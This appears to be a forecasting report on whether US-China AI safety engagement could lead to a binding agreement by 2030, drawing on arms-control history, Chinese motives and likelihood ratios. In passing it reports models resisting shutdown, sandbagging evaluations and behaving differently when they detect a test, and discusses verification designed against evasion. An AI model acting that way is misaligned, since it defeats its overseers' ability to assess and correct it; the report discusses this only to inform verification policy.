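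Gill and Medeiros also found deep reservations about the treaty among China's military scientists. Some of the people best able to discuss verification with foreigners therefore also had the most to lose from a ban, and the leadership overruled them.

The treaty was the first multilateral agreement in which China accepted a verifiable cap on its own weapons. China and the United States both ratified another such agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 1997. China can therefore accept binding limits and inspections in an agreement that includes the United States. Nuclear weapons may be a harder case. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) quotes Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under President Obama, as saying that China did not seem "the least bit interested" in formal talks on limiting its own arsenal.

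### Did taking part change Chinese policy?

Two scholars of Chinese arms control disagree about how much these contacts mattered. Johnston, in *Social States*, a study of Chinese diplomats from 1980 to 2000, argues that taking part in international security institutions led China to accept more limits on itself. He suggests that newcomers may copy how others behave, seek approval and avoid embarrassment, or be persuaded by what they hear. If he is right, even modest participation could gradually make an agreement more likely.

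Medeiros studied China's exports of nuclear and missile technology and concluded that American policy (trade, sanctions and the promise of better relations) explained most of the major changes, while exchanges between scientists played only a supporting role. His best evidence is that the two kinds of exports changed differently. China came to accept that the spread of nuclear weapons threatened its own security, and it tightened its nuclear controls considerably. Few Chinese officials thought the same about missiles, and many connected the issue with American arms sales to Taiwan, so progress was slow and unreliable. Chinese experts discussed both subjects with foreigners, so contact alone cannot explain the difference.

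Medeiros also found that expertise often followed diplomacy. China's foreign ministry set up a disarmament division with five officials in 1982 because China had joined international talks and needed people who understood them. By the late 1990s the division had become a department of about 40. China's expert community therefore grew partly because of commitments the government had already made, which makes its growth a less useful early sign of new ones.

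Medeiros nevertheless reports some evidence for Johnston's view. He cites an earlier study by Johnston and Paul Evans for the claim that American physicist Richard Garwin's arguments helped persuade a Chinese weapons institute to support joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China did in 1992. But persuasion could also work against American policy. Scientists from an American group critical of missile defence explained the dangers of such systems to young Chinese researchers, who then pressed their foreign ministry to take up the issue. By 1999 China was running a diplomatic campaign against the American missile defence programme. Medeiros concluded that the Chinese had become more sophisticated "interlocutors and adversaries".

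Johnston's explanation of the 1996 treaty, that concern for China's image mattered more than any reward Washington offered, seems the better one. But this influence came from public pressure during negotiations on a specific treaty, so we should not expect the same effect from a private workshop on test methods.

### Exchanges that led nowhere

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1991 its members asked government experts to study whether verification was scientifically possible. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including declarations, laboratory visits and sample testing. They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could make the convention more effective.

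This was a more encouraging answer than the seismologists had given in 1959, and it led the members to open negotiations on a binding protocol in 1994. By early 2001 the chairman had produced a full draft of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its biodefence programme and its companies. The negotiations collapsed, and the convention still has no verification system.

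The experts had shown that verification could help, but they could not decide how much uncertainty a government should tolerate or what inspections were worth to its companies. Richards and Zavales describe the same problem in the test ban debates, where officials asked scientists whether monitoring was good enough. Scientists can estimate how many violations a system would miss, but whether that number is acceptable is a political choice.

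Some less famous exchanges failed before treaty negotiations began. In November 1958, less than three months after the Conference of Experts ended, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met again in Geneva to discuss preventing surprise attacks. They could not agree on what to discuss, and the meeting ended after six weeks. More recently, the UN General Assembly asked up to 25 government experts to study the verification of nuclear disarmament in 2021 and 2022, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. No treaty negotiations appear to have followed.

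Governments sometimes prefer scientific exchange without a binding agreement. Mantilla argues in *Deflective Cooperation* that when states face pressure to create an institution but disagree about its merits, they may set up a weak one to save face. An expert group can serve the same purpose, since a government can point to it as progress while putting off decisions on limits.

### How often, and how long?

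| Exchange | Agreement | Years between them | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference of Experts, 1958 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 5 | Leaders left out underground tests |
| Surprise attack conference, 1958 | None | – | No common agenda |
| Group of Scientific Experts, from 1976 | Comprehensive test ban, signed 1996, not in force | 20 | End of the Cold War |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Verification protocols, 1990 | 2 | Leaders wanted to ratify an existing limit |
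| US National Academy talks with Chinese scientists, from 1988 | None between the two countries | – | No mandate to negotiate |
| Biological verification study, 1992–93 | None; talks collapsed in 2001 | – | American rejection |
| US–China laboratory exchanges, 1995–99 | None | – | Spying allegations |
| UN study of disarmament verification, 2021–22 | None so far | – | No negotiations |

Three of these eight exchanges were followed by a signed agreement, and two by one that entered into force. Only the Joint Verification Experiment was followed by an agreement within four years, roughly the time left for a forecast with a 2030 deadline.

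Even these figures are probably too hopeful, because exchanges that led nowhere are easily forgotten. Successful ones are recorded in histories and anniversary lectures, often by people who took part or by organisations that the resulting treaty created. If twelve other exchanges failed and left little trace, the share that led to an agreement in force would be two out of 20 (10%) instead of two out of eight (25%). Nobody knows how many cases have been forgotten, so nobody can calculate a reliable success rate from the historical record.

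Long-lived exchanges also distort the record. The seismologists' group gets credit for the 1996 treaty partly because it lasted until the Cold War ended. If its funding had run out in 1986, it would look like a failure, even though its science up to then would have been just as good.

The list also leaves out agreements that needed no comparable exchange. States banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without a long programme of joint experiments, and banned biological weapons in 1972 without solving how to verify compliance. The absence of technical cooperation is therefore not strong evidence that an agreement is impossible.

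### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI evaluators face a version of the problem that held up the 1974 treaty. Seismic readings were hard to interpret until both sides knew about the rock around the explosion, and a model's test score is similarly hard to interpret without details of the computing power, tools and instructions it had. If American and Chinese institutes tested the same model in a joint exercise, they could learn whether their results agreed and, if not, why. As the history of cavity explosions suggests, a monitoring system that works on honest tests may fail when a developer wants to hide something. It may also fail if a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

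The United States and Britain can test published Chinese models without China's permission, much as they can monitor distant nuclear explosions. But an unreleased model in a guarded data centre gives off no signal of its abilities comparable to an explosion's seismic waves, so an agreement covering such models would require much more access than the partial test ban did.

The Joint Verification Experiment is an even less exact parallel, because its scientists worked from a signed treaty with a numerical limit. The United States and China have no agreed limit on AI for evaluators to measure, and the incident channel they announced in September 2026 does not set one.

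Biology is probably a closer comparison to AI than nuclear testing is. Equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, just as a model that finds software flaws can help repair the software or attack it. In both fields, much of the work happens in private companies that fear losing secrets to inspectors, whereas governments owned the nuclear test sites and could order them opened. The United States rejected the biological protocol partly to protect its companies, and it would have stronger commercial reasons to be wary of AI inspections.

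AI also changes much faster than anything the seismologists had to measure. They could spend twenty years improving their network because the physics of an explosion stayed the same, whereas the Shanghai AI Laboratory's findings on cyberattacks were out of date within months. Evaluators who began working together now could still develop lasting rules for running and reporting tests, but they would have to keep replacing the tests during negotiations.

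## Why does China take part?

China probably takes part in AI safety work for several reasons, and not all of them would lead it to accept a binding agreement. Fear of losing control of AI would give the government a reason to accept limits, but it could look responsible or learn how British evaluators work without accepting any.

Observers have proposed five main explanations: concern about catastrophe, desire for status, desire to learn, desire to slow the United States, and initiative by scientists whom the state tolerates. The evidence for status is the strongest, and signs of real concern about catastrophe grew in 2026. The evidence that Beijing mainly wants to slow the United States is weak.

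### Concern about catastrophe

Optimists believe that China's leaders take catastrophic risks seriously and want other countries to be careful too. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this case in April 2026 with a collection of Chinese statements. MIRI wrote that China had "consistently signaled a willingness to engage" on AI governance since at least 2017. In one of the collection's 11 entries, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the 2025 World Economic Forum that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He offered to discuss "robust rules" under the UN.

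In October MIRI added stronger official evidence to the collection. The cybersecurity standards committee TC260 had written in September that AI showed a self-accelerating trend of "recursive self-improvement" that might outrun human control. The committee also covered reports of models resisting shutdown and deliberately doing badly on evaluations. TC260 writes standards for Chinese developers, so these statements are harder to dismiss as meant to impress foreigners. Its 2025 framework had already widened the committee's concerns to include the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

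The collection shows that Chinese officials sometimes discuss losing control of AI, and foreign negotiators can quote their words back to them. It can't show how much priority the leaders give the subject, because MIRI was looking for promising signals and did not weigh them against discouraging ones. Several of the people quoted are scholars who don't speak for the government. None of the 11 April entries contains an offer to foreigners of a joint test, access to a model or an inspection.

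MIRI's use of Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech in Shanghai shows how selective quotation can mislead. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for AI to remain "always under human control". MIRI quoted both phrases but left out his next sentence, which urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a criticism of American chip controls.

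Specialists disagree about what Xi meant by control. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called the remark his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. But she noted that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She could not tell whether China's leaders shared the worries of foreign safety researchers. Paul Triolo was more impressed and called Xi's reference to safety "groundbreaking".

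Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) gives the best evidence for doubt. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter data governance, but not slower development. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) had already warned that parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety were "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies.

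Chinese leaders may worry more about criminals and terrorists misusing AI than about models escaping control. Alvin Graylin concluded from his conversations in Shanghai that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support, while joint work against misuse in cyber, biology and chemistry might. This matters for forecasts of a binding agreement because the two governments could agree to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists without limiting what either country builds.

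Even a government that feared losing control of AI might prefer to act alone. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does. He treats a binding agreement as a bonus.

### Status and a voice in the rules

Other observers think Beijing mainly wants a leading role in governing AI. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) describes how the Shanghai conference grew from a showcase for domestic policy into a platform for China's global vision. The 2026 conference was the first that Xi attended. Earlier guests such as Elon Musk and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt were absent, and Thome thinks China was appealing above all to developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina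 that WAICO was a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to draw developing countries towards Chinese technology.

Xi's promises support this reading. He offered developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. He attached no number, deadline or institution to his remarks on loss of control. But Thome's account of the speech is about as selective as MIRI's, because Thome quotes the training offer and does not discuss those remarks.

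Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, believes China makes its safety statements for show, to put Americans "in an unfavorable light", according to *US, China and artificial intelligence*, 1news.az's summary of an Economist article. In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, however, Singer and colleagues thought Chinese leaders had signalled some concern about safety but gave priority to innovation and economic growth.

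Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while their own models lagged. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, she said, China needs to show foreign customers and governments that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the change is "strategic or opportunistic".

A wish for status can still lead a country to make binding commitments, as it probably did for China with the 1996 nuclear test ban. But no comparable treaty exists for frontier AI, and the United States isn't asking for one, so for now China can look responsible without accepting limits.

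### Learning from foreign evaluators

Chinese testers can learn a lot from seeing how others work. AI Frontiers cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of British software as a sign that Chinese researchers are adapting foreign practices. Sheehan notes that technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States but newer in China. He thinks Americans could learn in return from China's experience with registering models and requiring tests.

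Sheehan accepts that test methods can also help a rival build dangerous abilities. He would share a technique that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary, but would closely watch the balance between safety and capability. If the technical details were too risky, he would share only broader approaches to testing.

Each side suspects the other of taking part to gather information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that former American officials valued the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Some people in China fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese technical secrets, according to the Economist article *MAD problem*. A government that took part only to learn would have little reason to continue once its evaluators had caught up.

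### Slowing the leader

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China wants AI arms control for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat. The law would force American companies to obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Second, China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains by slowing everyone else.

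A country that is behind has an interest in slowing the leader, but their evidence that China is acting on that interest is thin. As evidence of cheating, they cite China's conduct under trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record, none of which shows China breaking an arms control treaty. They also cite no Chinese proposal to cap frontier models, though a government trying to slow the leader should want such a cap.

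Tong Zhao, a nuclear arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" of the 19th century left officials wary of deals that could slow China down or lock it into second place. This distrust fits China's long reluctance to discuss limits on its smaller nuclear arsenal.

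When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). This would be a strange answer if China's main aim were to slow American laboratories. But Amodei also wanted to keep the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so Beijing was rejecting both ideas together. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) said that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China.

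Chinese negotiators seem more interested in removing limits on their own companies than in placing new ones on American companies. The Economist reported that they refused to discuss safety at the 2024 Geneva talks until Washington lifted its chip controls, although the White House's account suggests the refusal was not total. In Shanghai in 2026, the request Graylin heard most often was to take Chinese companies off American sanctions and export-control lists. Sheehan advises American officials to walk away if their counterparts only want to trade safety promises for chips.

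### Scientists with permission

Much of the initiative may have come from scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that concern about AI safety first grew in China's elite technical community and only later gained some support among senior policymakers. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly argues that Xi does not decide all Chinese policy and that leading thinkers help to shape it. On this account, people like Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng take part because they are worried, and the state allows it because it gives up little by doing so.

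The history of unofficial talks fits this explanation. CISS, the Tsinghua centre for international security, has held 14 rounds of dialogue on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, and the scholars kept meeting after the official talks lapsed. Such concerns also have an audience in China. When Amodei published an essay on AI's dangers in January 2026, the influential Chinese account AI Era summarised it the next day. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) describes the summary as faithful and earnest.

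However, Lee finds that scientists who study frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial bureaucracies. The scientists can sign statements and compare benchmarks, but they can't open a company's unreleased model or agree to inspections. They also could not have created the government incident channel announced in September. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan said official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

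### How Chinese scholars explain it

Chinese scholars who favour cooperation mostly appeal to shared danger. Xiao Qian of CISS argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, one country could mistake a malfunction in another's system for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants China and the United States to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. According to AI Safety in China, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank, wrote in May that only those two countries could lead the world towards effective governance. The think tank cited the International AI Safety Report, so the Report reaches some people who write about Chinese foreign policy.

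Dong Ting, another scholar at CISS, addresses inspection more directly. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) accuses Washington of mixing safety with industrial policy. Dong argues that American institutions write most of the standards for judging American models, and that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" also help to protect selected companies and justify export controls. An evaluation system built around closed American models therefore looks self-interested to Beijing. But Dong also concedes that a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure Washington.

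Dong proposes starting with verification instead of waiting for trust. Before a model's release, third parties would run repeatable tests for attack code, dangerous knowledge and deception. After release, tamper-evident records would show which model ran and what it did. Cryptography could let outsiders confirm that something had happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, Dong wants checks to be continuous, independent, jointly designed, and planned on the assumption that states will try to evade them.

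These terms are close to what a binding agreement would need, and they are hard to reconcile with the claim that China wants only unverifiable promises. However, Dong discusses Anthropic by name but no Chinese developer, and does not say who would inspect a laboratory in Beijing. The article shows that a scholar at a leading Chinese university can publicly argue for intrusive checks, but not that any ministry agrees.

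### Telling the motives apart

A government acting on only one of these motives would behave roughly as follows.

| Motive | Joint tests | Access to unreleased models | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about catastrophe | Yes, on dangers both sides fear | Possible, if mutual | Possible, if mutual |
| Status | Yes, in public and on equal terms | Unlikely | Only under rules China helped to write |
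| Learning | Yes, preferably of foreign models | Wants to see others' models but not show its own | Little interest |
| Slowing the United States | Yes, of American models | Wants American companies to give access | Wants it abroad and evades it at home |
| Scientists' initiative | Small academic exercises | No, because companies control the models | No, because only the state can agree |

China has several overlapping motives for taking part. Its government includes security officials who want control, economic planners who want AI adopted quickly, and a smaller group worried about frontier risks. All of them can support the same meeting for different reasons.

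Yi Zeng's seat on the Report's advisory panel is consistent with every explanation in the table. The Chinese government might want him there because it worries about AI risks, cares about its image, hopes to learn from the drafts, or wants to encourage warnings that might slow American companies. He may also have wanted the job himself and received permission.

Graylin thinks China's motives matter less than sceptics suppose. He calls the sceptics "right about motive but wrong about consequence", because even a self-interested China could agree to a shared set of evaluations that gave Washington something to check. He cites the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, whose signatories were adversaries and expected to remain so. This is a good argument for accepting a useful arrangement when China offers one, but a forecaster still needs to know China's motive because it affects whether China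 would go on to accept limits.

The most revealing step would be for Beijing to accept a test that could embarrass a Chinese company. For example, American and Chinese institutes could agree to test an unreleased Alibaba model together and publish the results whatever they found. A government worried about catastrophe might accept, while one that wanted prestige or foreign know-how would have much less reason to. Scientists could not arrange such a test alone. CAICT published poor results for Chinese coding models in 2025, but it controlled the tests and the models were already public.

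If China cooperated in private, that would be evidence against status as its main motive, because a government gains no prestige from an exchange nobody hears about. But outsiders might not learn of the cooperation for years. If China refused even a proposed slowdown that also relaxed chip controls, it would be hard to argue that its main aim was to slow American laboratories.

Forecasters can also watch whether China's interest in safety changes as its models catch up. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, compared with 15% early in the year. A government that wanted to slow its rivals should lose interest in safety as the gap closes, whereas Lu's account implies that it will talk about safety more. Chinese leaders have talked about it more so far, but AI models also became more dangerous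 in 2026, so growing concern would explain the change equally well.

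## Which kinds of engagement should change a forecast, and by how much?

Most of what China does today in AI safety should hardly change a forecast of a binding agreement. Seats on scientific panels, joint statements and conferences would raise a 4% forecast by one or two percentage points at most. Joint tests with American evaluators would double or nearly triple it, and access to unreleased models would raise it to between 14% and 25%. Evidence about China can raise a forecast only by a limited amount, because the United States would have to want the agreement too.

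### What forecasters have published

No published forecast matches the target, an agreement legally binding on both countries that limits advanced AI or sets conditions on it. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has the closest question, on an agreement to limit frontier AI. Two older questions on the site are about treaties: *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) and *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*. Metaculus also ran a forecasting workshop in 2023 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is about a complete halt to development above some threshold.

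| Wording | Source | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | Metaculus | June 2026 | 9% |
| The US and China will "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" | Metaculus | July 2025 | 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035, 40% by 2040 |
| Any such treaty will be "signed by the US and China" | Metaculus | January 2025 | 35% by 2030, 59% by 2035, 71% by 2040 |
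| The US and China will sign a treaty "requiring mutual transparency over large training runs" | Metaculus workshop | 2023 | 16% by 2030 |
| "International moratorium on frontier AGI development" by the end of 2033 | Manifold | March 2026 | 23% |

The 9% forecast is the most recent of the US-China figures, and 144 people contributed to it. But the question doesn't say the agreement must be legally binding, so a joint statement might count. The forecast was also made before the two governments agreed in September to open an incident channel.

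The two treaty questions suggest how much wording can matter. Forecasters thought a signed treaty by 2030 was about twice as likely as one to which both countries were party. Some gap makes sense, since a president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves. But only 19 people had answered the question about signing. The other question had 22 forecasters in August 2025, when its 2030 forecast had fallen to 16%, according to *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects questions on AI. With groups this small, part of the gap may come from who happened to answer. Both questions would also count a treaty that only monitors AI development, which might fall short of the target.

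The workshop's 16% is even weaker evidence. On average, five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had "low to moderate resilience", meaning new information could easily change them. Manifold's moratorium market has few traders and would resolve "yes" for a "coordinated policy" even without an agreement.

Other forecasting questions don't require China to take part. In July 2026, Metaculus users gave a 35% chance that at least three G7 countries would join a new international body on AI safety before 2029 (*Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*). Another Manifold question was about a legally binding agreement in 2026, centred on AI and signed by three or more countries. The WAICO agreement appears to meet those conditions, although it places no known limit on any model.

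Expert surveys have not provided the missing number either. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which received 362 responses between April and June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules. The median rating was 29, which is not a 29% probability of a treaty. Respondents most often chose a US-China deal as the most likely trigger for a binding multilateral agreement. Of those who gave their location, 84% were in North America and only 3% in East Asia and the Pacific, so the survey is weak evidence of Chinese views on the question.

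The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* includes a question on when a major government will restrict the release of a model. A government could do that without an international agreement.

### Choosing a starting point

The calculations below start from a 4% chance that an agreement meeting the target will be in force by the end of 2030. This estimate is a judgement based on the 9% forecast on Metaculus. If about a third of the agreements those forecasters had in mind would be legally binding and in force, that leaves 3%, and the two extra years add roughly one percentage point. Someone who trusted the older treaty questions would start higher.

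The June 2026 forecasters could already have known about the International AI Safety Report, the Dialogues and CnAISDA, so their figure already reflects that evidence, at least in part. A forecast that starts from their figure should change only in response to new information, so China's continued seat on the Report's panel is not a reason to raise it.

### A ratio for each degree

The likelihood ratios in this table are judgements made for this report. A 4% forecast means the odds of an agreement are 1:24, and Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1.1 raises the forecast to 4.4%, a ratio of 3 raises it to 11%, and a ratio of 6 raises it to 20%.

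| Degree of engagement | Likelihood ratio | A 4% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Individuals take part privately | 1.0–1.2 | 4.0–4.8% |
| 2. A government nominates experts | 1.0–1.2 | 4.0–4.8% |
| 3. A recognised national body speaks for the country | 1.1–1.4 | 4.4–5.5% |
| 4. Governments exchange test methods or incident warnings | 1.3–2, once exchanges happen | 5.1–7.7% |
| 5. Institutes run tests jointly | 2–3 | 7.7–11% |
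| 6. Evaluators get access to the other side's unreleased models | 4–8 | 14–25% |
| 7. Governments agree on limits and check compliance | Above 10 | Above 29% |

Each ratio covers all the steps up to that degree. If China reached degree 4 and later degree 5, a forecaster should replace the degree 4 ratio with the degree 5 ratio, because multiplying them would count the earlier steps twice.

**Degrees 1 and 2.** China would probably let its scientists attend meetings, and would nominate an expert when asked, whether or not it wanted an agreement. A likelihood ratio of 1.2 would require less routine engagement. For example, officials from the Ministry of State Security might join the Dialogues in 12% of futures with an agreement and 10% of those without one.

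**Degree 3.** Choosing a national body takes slightly more commitment, because the government has to decide who may speak for it. CnAISDA belongs at the bottom of the range because it has no evaluators. Asia Society argues that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It finds a similar problem in Washington, where a June 2026 executive order began a classified process for evaluating cyber abilities but left it voluntary, with several agencies competing to lead. A Chinese body would rate 1.4 if it had the legal power to examine unreleased models and the authority to negotiate with foreign evaluators. Even that would mostly show that China was regulating its own companies.

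The range for degree 4 applies only when the governments actually exchange something. The promises of autumn 2026 justify a ratio of about 1.1, since the two sides have not visibly kept them. Even regular exchanges would justify only a modest ratio, because two governments could continue them for decades without discussing a limit. Brookings describes the kind of dialogue it recommends as "not a negotiation at all". Each side would explain how it identifies and reduces a specific risk, and update the other regularly.

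The ratio should also depend on the subject of the exchange. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment recommended that the two countries start with how to test models for extreme risks, because tests in both are new and mostly unstandardised and models keep changing after release. Regular exchanges of unpublished methods for such tests would justify a ratio near 2, because negotiators might later want to limit the abilities being tested. A single warning about a minor incident would justify a ratio of about 1.3.

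**Degree 5.** Suppose American and Chinese institutes would run a joint test by the end of 2028 in 45% of futures with an agreement and 18% of those without one. The likelihood ratio is then 45/18, or 2.5. It should not be much higher, because members of the Network test together and have accepted no limits on their models. But a joint test would require rivals to show each other how they work and explain why their results differed, so the ratio should not be much lower either.

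A successful joint test could also make an agreement easier to reach. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on why states might join or leave such agreements, suggests that states may trust a condition more if an earlier agreement used it successfully. Negotiators could point to a joint test as a method that had worked for both sides, though it is not itself an agreement. A test of hacking ability on unpublished tasks would be worth about 3, and one on published weights with public benchmarks about 2.

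**Degree 6.** Chinese officials have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to unreleased models. If they let American evaluators examine one, they would be accepting a security risk that a government interested only in its image could easily avoid. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, access came after a limit had been negotiated, so access to models might also mean that China and the United States had privately agreed on more. One-way access to a single model would justify a ratio of about 4, and regular mutual access about 8. If a company arranged access without government approval, the ratio would be closer to 1.5.

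The range stops at 8 because Britain and the United States have shared unreleased models for two years without agreeing to limit them, though how allies behave is an imperfect guide to how rivals would.

**Degree 7.** Governments that had agreed on limits and begun checking compliance would have completed most of the steps toward a binding agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal with a full draft treaty, describes one possible arrangement. The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, and each would check on the other using its own intelligence and shared information.

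If the two countries already inspect each other under a narrow political commitment, perhaps on one dangerous AI capability, a likelihood ratio of 10 is suitable, because both governments might prefer to keep the commitment voluntary. That ratio raises the forecast to only 29%. Broad limits with intrusive checks could justify a ratio of 50, which would raise the forecast to 68%. The remaining doubt would be about the agreement's legal form and US Senate approval.

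### Four events, one decision

Suppose that next spring the American and Chinese governments hold their delayed dialogue, open the incident channel, exchange test methods and send evaluators to each other's institutes. Each event alone warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A forecaster who treats the events as independent multiplies the four ratios to get 5.1 and raises the forecast from 4% to 17%.

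But all four events might follow from one decision by Trump and Xi to deepen the talks. Suppose they would make that decision in 85% of futures with an agreement and 50% of those without one. After the decision, each event has a 90% chance of happening. Without it, each has a 15% chance. The chance of any one event is then:

- in futures with an agreement, 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.79;
- in futures without one, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.53.

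The ratio for one event is still 1.5. If all four happen, the leaders almost certainly made the decision, but the events provide no evidence beyond that. The joint ratio is therefore 0.85/0.5, or 1.7, which raises the forecast to 6.6%. A fifth or sixth event from the same decision would barely raise it further.

To judge whether several events count as separate evidence, a forecaster can ask whether one person or office could have stopped them all. Bessent proposed the incident channel, announced the expected exchange of test methods and described the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, so these are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Evidence from offices with different interests would add more. If China's commerce ministry exempted foreign evaluators from new export controls, and the industry ministry separately paid for joint tests, a forecaster could reasonably count both,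 though not as fully independent evidence.

### Why China is only half the forecast

An agreement needs a willing China, a willing United States at the same time, and a text that both conclude and ratify before the deadline. Suppose the chance is 40% for China, 15% for the United States if China is willing, and 40% for the text if both are:

**0.4 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.024, or 2.4%**

These three inputs are invented. The result is below the 4% used earlier, but neither figure is precise enough for the difference to matter. It is more useful to compare how the result changes when one input changes.

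| Change | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| China's willingness rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 3.6% |
| American willingness rises from 0.15 to 0.3 | 4.8% |
| China is certain to be willing | 6% |

Even if China's figure rose to 1, the forecast would be only 6%, so evidence that concerns China alone can't justify a likelihood ratio above about 2.6 in this example. The ratios for degrees 6 and 7 can be higher because those steps need both governments. If mutual access to unreleased models raised China's figure to 0.7, the American figure to 0.35 and the chance of concluding a text to 0.5, the forecast would be 12%, equivalent to a ratio of nearly 6.

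American willingness has more room to rise, but there are few signs of it rising. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails in September, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before 2031 (*Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal*, 2021). Three of the four main factors that Metaculus displayed on the question about a new AI safety body concerned American opposition.

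A change in the American lead could make a binding agreement more or less likely. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* assumes that American models remain about seven months ahead and notes that states' incentives may depend heavily on this gap. If the lead shrank, Washington might see less to lose from mutual limits, or it might become more afraid of falling behind.

The two governments' attitudes also influence each other. In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank, warned that important groups might not take up the idea of slowing frontier development until Washington or Beijing made it a priority. A serious American offer could therefore raise the Chinese figure as well as the American one.

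An accident could move both governments to act faster than any exchange of test methods. Participants in the 2023 workshop gave a 10% chance that the United States would restrict computing power by 2025, but 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. The odds rise almost fourfold, which is more than a joint test would justify. The organisers defined this kind of catastrophe loosely, as a disaster that led a senior official of a major power to express concern publicly. In the Council on Foreign Relations survey, over 70% of respondents thought a serious accident would make AI governance more coherent.

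### Bad news

**China stays outside the Network.** Nobody is known to have invited China, so another year of absence should get a ratio between 0.95 and 1, which leaves the forecast at about 4%. China's absence could still make some agreements harder to write. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes a treaty under which a global network of safety institutes, which must include China, would judge whether a model was safe. If the members invited China to a joint exercise and it refused without a good reason, the ratio would be about 0.7 and the forecast would fall to 2.8%.

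If a government would deliberately cancel a round of talks in 35% of futures with a binding agreement and 50% of those without one, a cancellation should multiply the odds of an agreement by 0.7. A cancellation over tariffs should lower the odds less, multiplying them by perhaps 0.9, because it would reveal little about either government's view of AI. A delay of a few weeks should multiply them by about 0.95.

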